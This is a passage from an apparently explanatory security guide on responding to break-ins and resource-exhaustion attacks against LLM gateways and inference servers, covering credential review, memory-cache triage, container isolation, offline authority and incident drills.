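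eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that, after a break-in at the gateway, operators review every credential, tool connection and service the gateway could reach. That includes the virtual keys the gateway issued, which the intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case copied from the database along with the provider keys.

### An exhausted server

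When the KV cache is full, the operator should first sort the running requests by caller and by the memory they occupy. If a few callers hold most of the cache, stopping their requests frees that memory at once. Refusing only their new requests frees it more slowly, because long answers already under way can take minutes to finish.

Restarting the server also frees the memory, but it erases the list of running requests and cuts off every user's answer. The users' programs then retry, and the attacker can too. If the server crashes by itself, the gateway's arrival entries show which request came just before each crash. If these requests all use the same feature, such as image input, the operator can turn it off until a patch is ready.

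If no caller stands out, the attacker may be using many accounts, and the next step is to tighten the joint limit for new accounts. If the gateway's token counts are normal but the machine is unusually busy, the cause may be a program that an intruder installed. Both the LiteLLM and Kestra intruders in Microsoft's investigation set up cryptocurrency miners.

When the attack stops, the operator might restore a quarter of the normal limits and add another quarter every ten minutes while watching cache use. Restoring them all at once could refill the cache with delayed requests.

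### When isolating a machine does harm

Isolating a machine means blocking its network connections except those the investigators need. Unlike turning the machine off, this doesn't erase its memory. In Wiz's LiteLLM case, for example, the miner's files were gone from the disk's directories, but the operating system kept a copy of the program while it ran. A restart would have destroyed that copy.

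If isolating a container makes it fail its health check, Kubernetes can automatically restart it and discard the evidence. The operator should remove the container from service and suspend automatic restarts before blocking its connections.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. Following this literally could give an attacker time to steal data. Copying 512 GB of memory at 1 GB a second takes about eight and a half minutes, while an attacker in the earlier bandwidth example could send out the customer list in 80 seconds. Blocking the network first and then copying the running machine's memory keeps nearly all the evidence, though some may be lost because malware can delete itself when it loses its connection.

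Isolation can also interrupt the service. Removing one of the two inference servers can overload the other at busy times, as it can during an update, and removing the only gateway stops the service entirely. A second gateway, prepared in advance with different keys, lets operators isolate the first and keep the service running.

If the intruder controls several machines, isolating one may prompt them to hide on the others or start destroying data. When there is no sign of ongoing theft or damage, it may be worth taking a few hours to find the other machines and isolate them all together. If data is leaving, the operator should act immediately.

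Someone must have the authority to take a model offline at any hour. In the coalition's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, an engineer carries it out, and legal staff are consulted. Reaching a lawyer at night could take hours, so the company should agree beforehand on the conditions under which the engineer on duty can act alone.

The operator should rebuild the machine from a clean image before returning it to service. The altered start-up files in the RAGFlow case could have survived a restart.

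### Exercises that test the controls together

The coalition recommends quarterly scenario discussions and practical drills that measure response times, but offers no evidence of how much they help. A joint drill can reveal faults that separate tests miss, such as a firewall that correctly blocks a connection but sends its log entry to a server nobody checks.

The nine-machine service could run this exercise in an afternoon, with a test account and harmless commands.

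| Test | Controls involved | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Use a test key from an unlisted address to request an unusual model | Key permissions, alerts | The gateway refuses the request and raises an alert |
| Send 30 requests for the longest permitted answers | Token and memory limits | The gateway refuses the excess and other users notice little |
| Start a shell from the inference server's program | Process monitoring | An alert arrives within minutes |
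| From that shell, try to contact the customer database and an outside address | Segmentation, egress filtering | Both attempts fail and appear in the firewall log |
| Redirect the test account's model log | Log protection | An alert arrives and the team restores the setting |
| Install an emergency update on one inference server | Patching, spare capacity | The service continues and the new version is running |

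For each test, the team should record when it began, when the alert arrived, when a person read it and when that person stopped the attack. Suppose a tester starts using a key at 14:00. The alert arrives at 14:04, and an engineer reads it at 14:19 and revokes the key at 14:31. Detection took four minutes, but the alert then went unread for 15, so a faster detector would help less than a better way to reach the engineer on duty. If the tester was spending $40 a minute, a daily cap of $150 would have stopped the spending in under four minutes, before the alert arrived. But if the key also gave access to a tool, the tester could have kept querying data until 14:31.

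The team should also record how many machines the tester reached, what share of the tester's actions appeared in the log, what share raised an alert, how many legitimate requests failed, and how long it took to restore full service. A few tests can't establish a reliable detection rate. Even if all ten test attacks raise an alert, at 95% confidence the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Repeating the same tests after each major change is more informative, because a new failure was probably caused by that change.

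Staff respond faster than usual when they expect a drill, so some drills should be unannounced. One manager should know about the drill and be able to stop it. The record should also include the number of false alarms in an ordinary week, because an engineer who normally receives hundreds a day is unlikely to react as quickly as in the drill.
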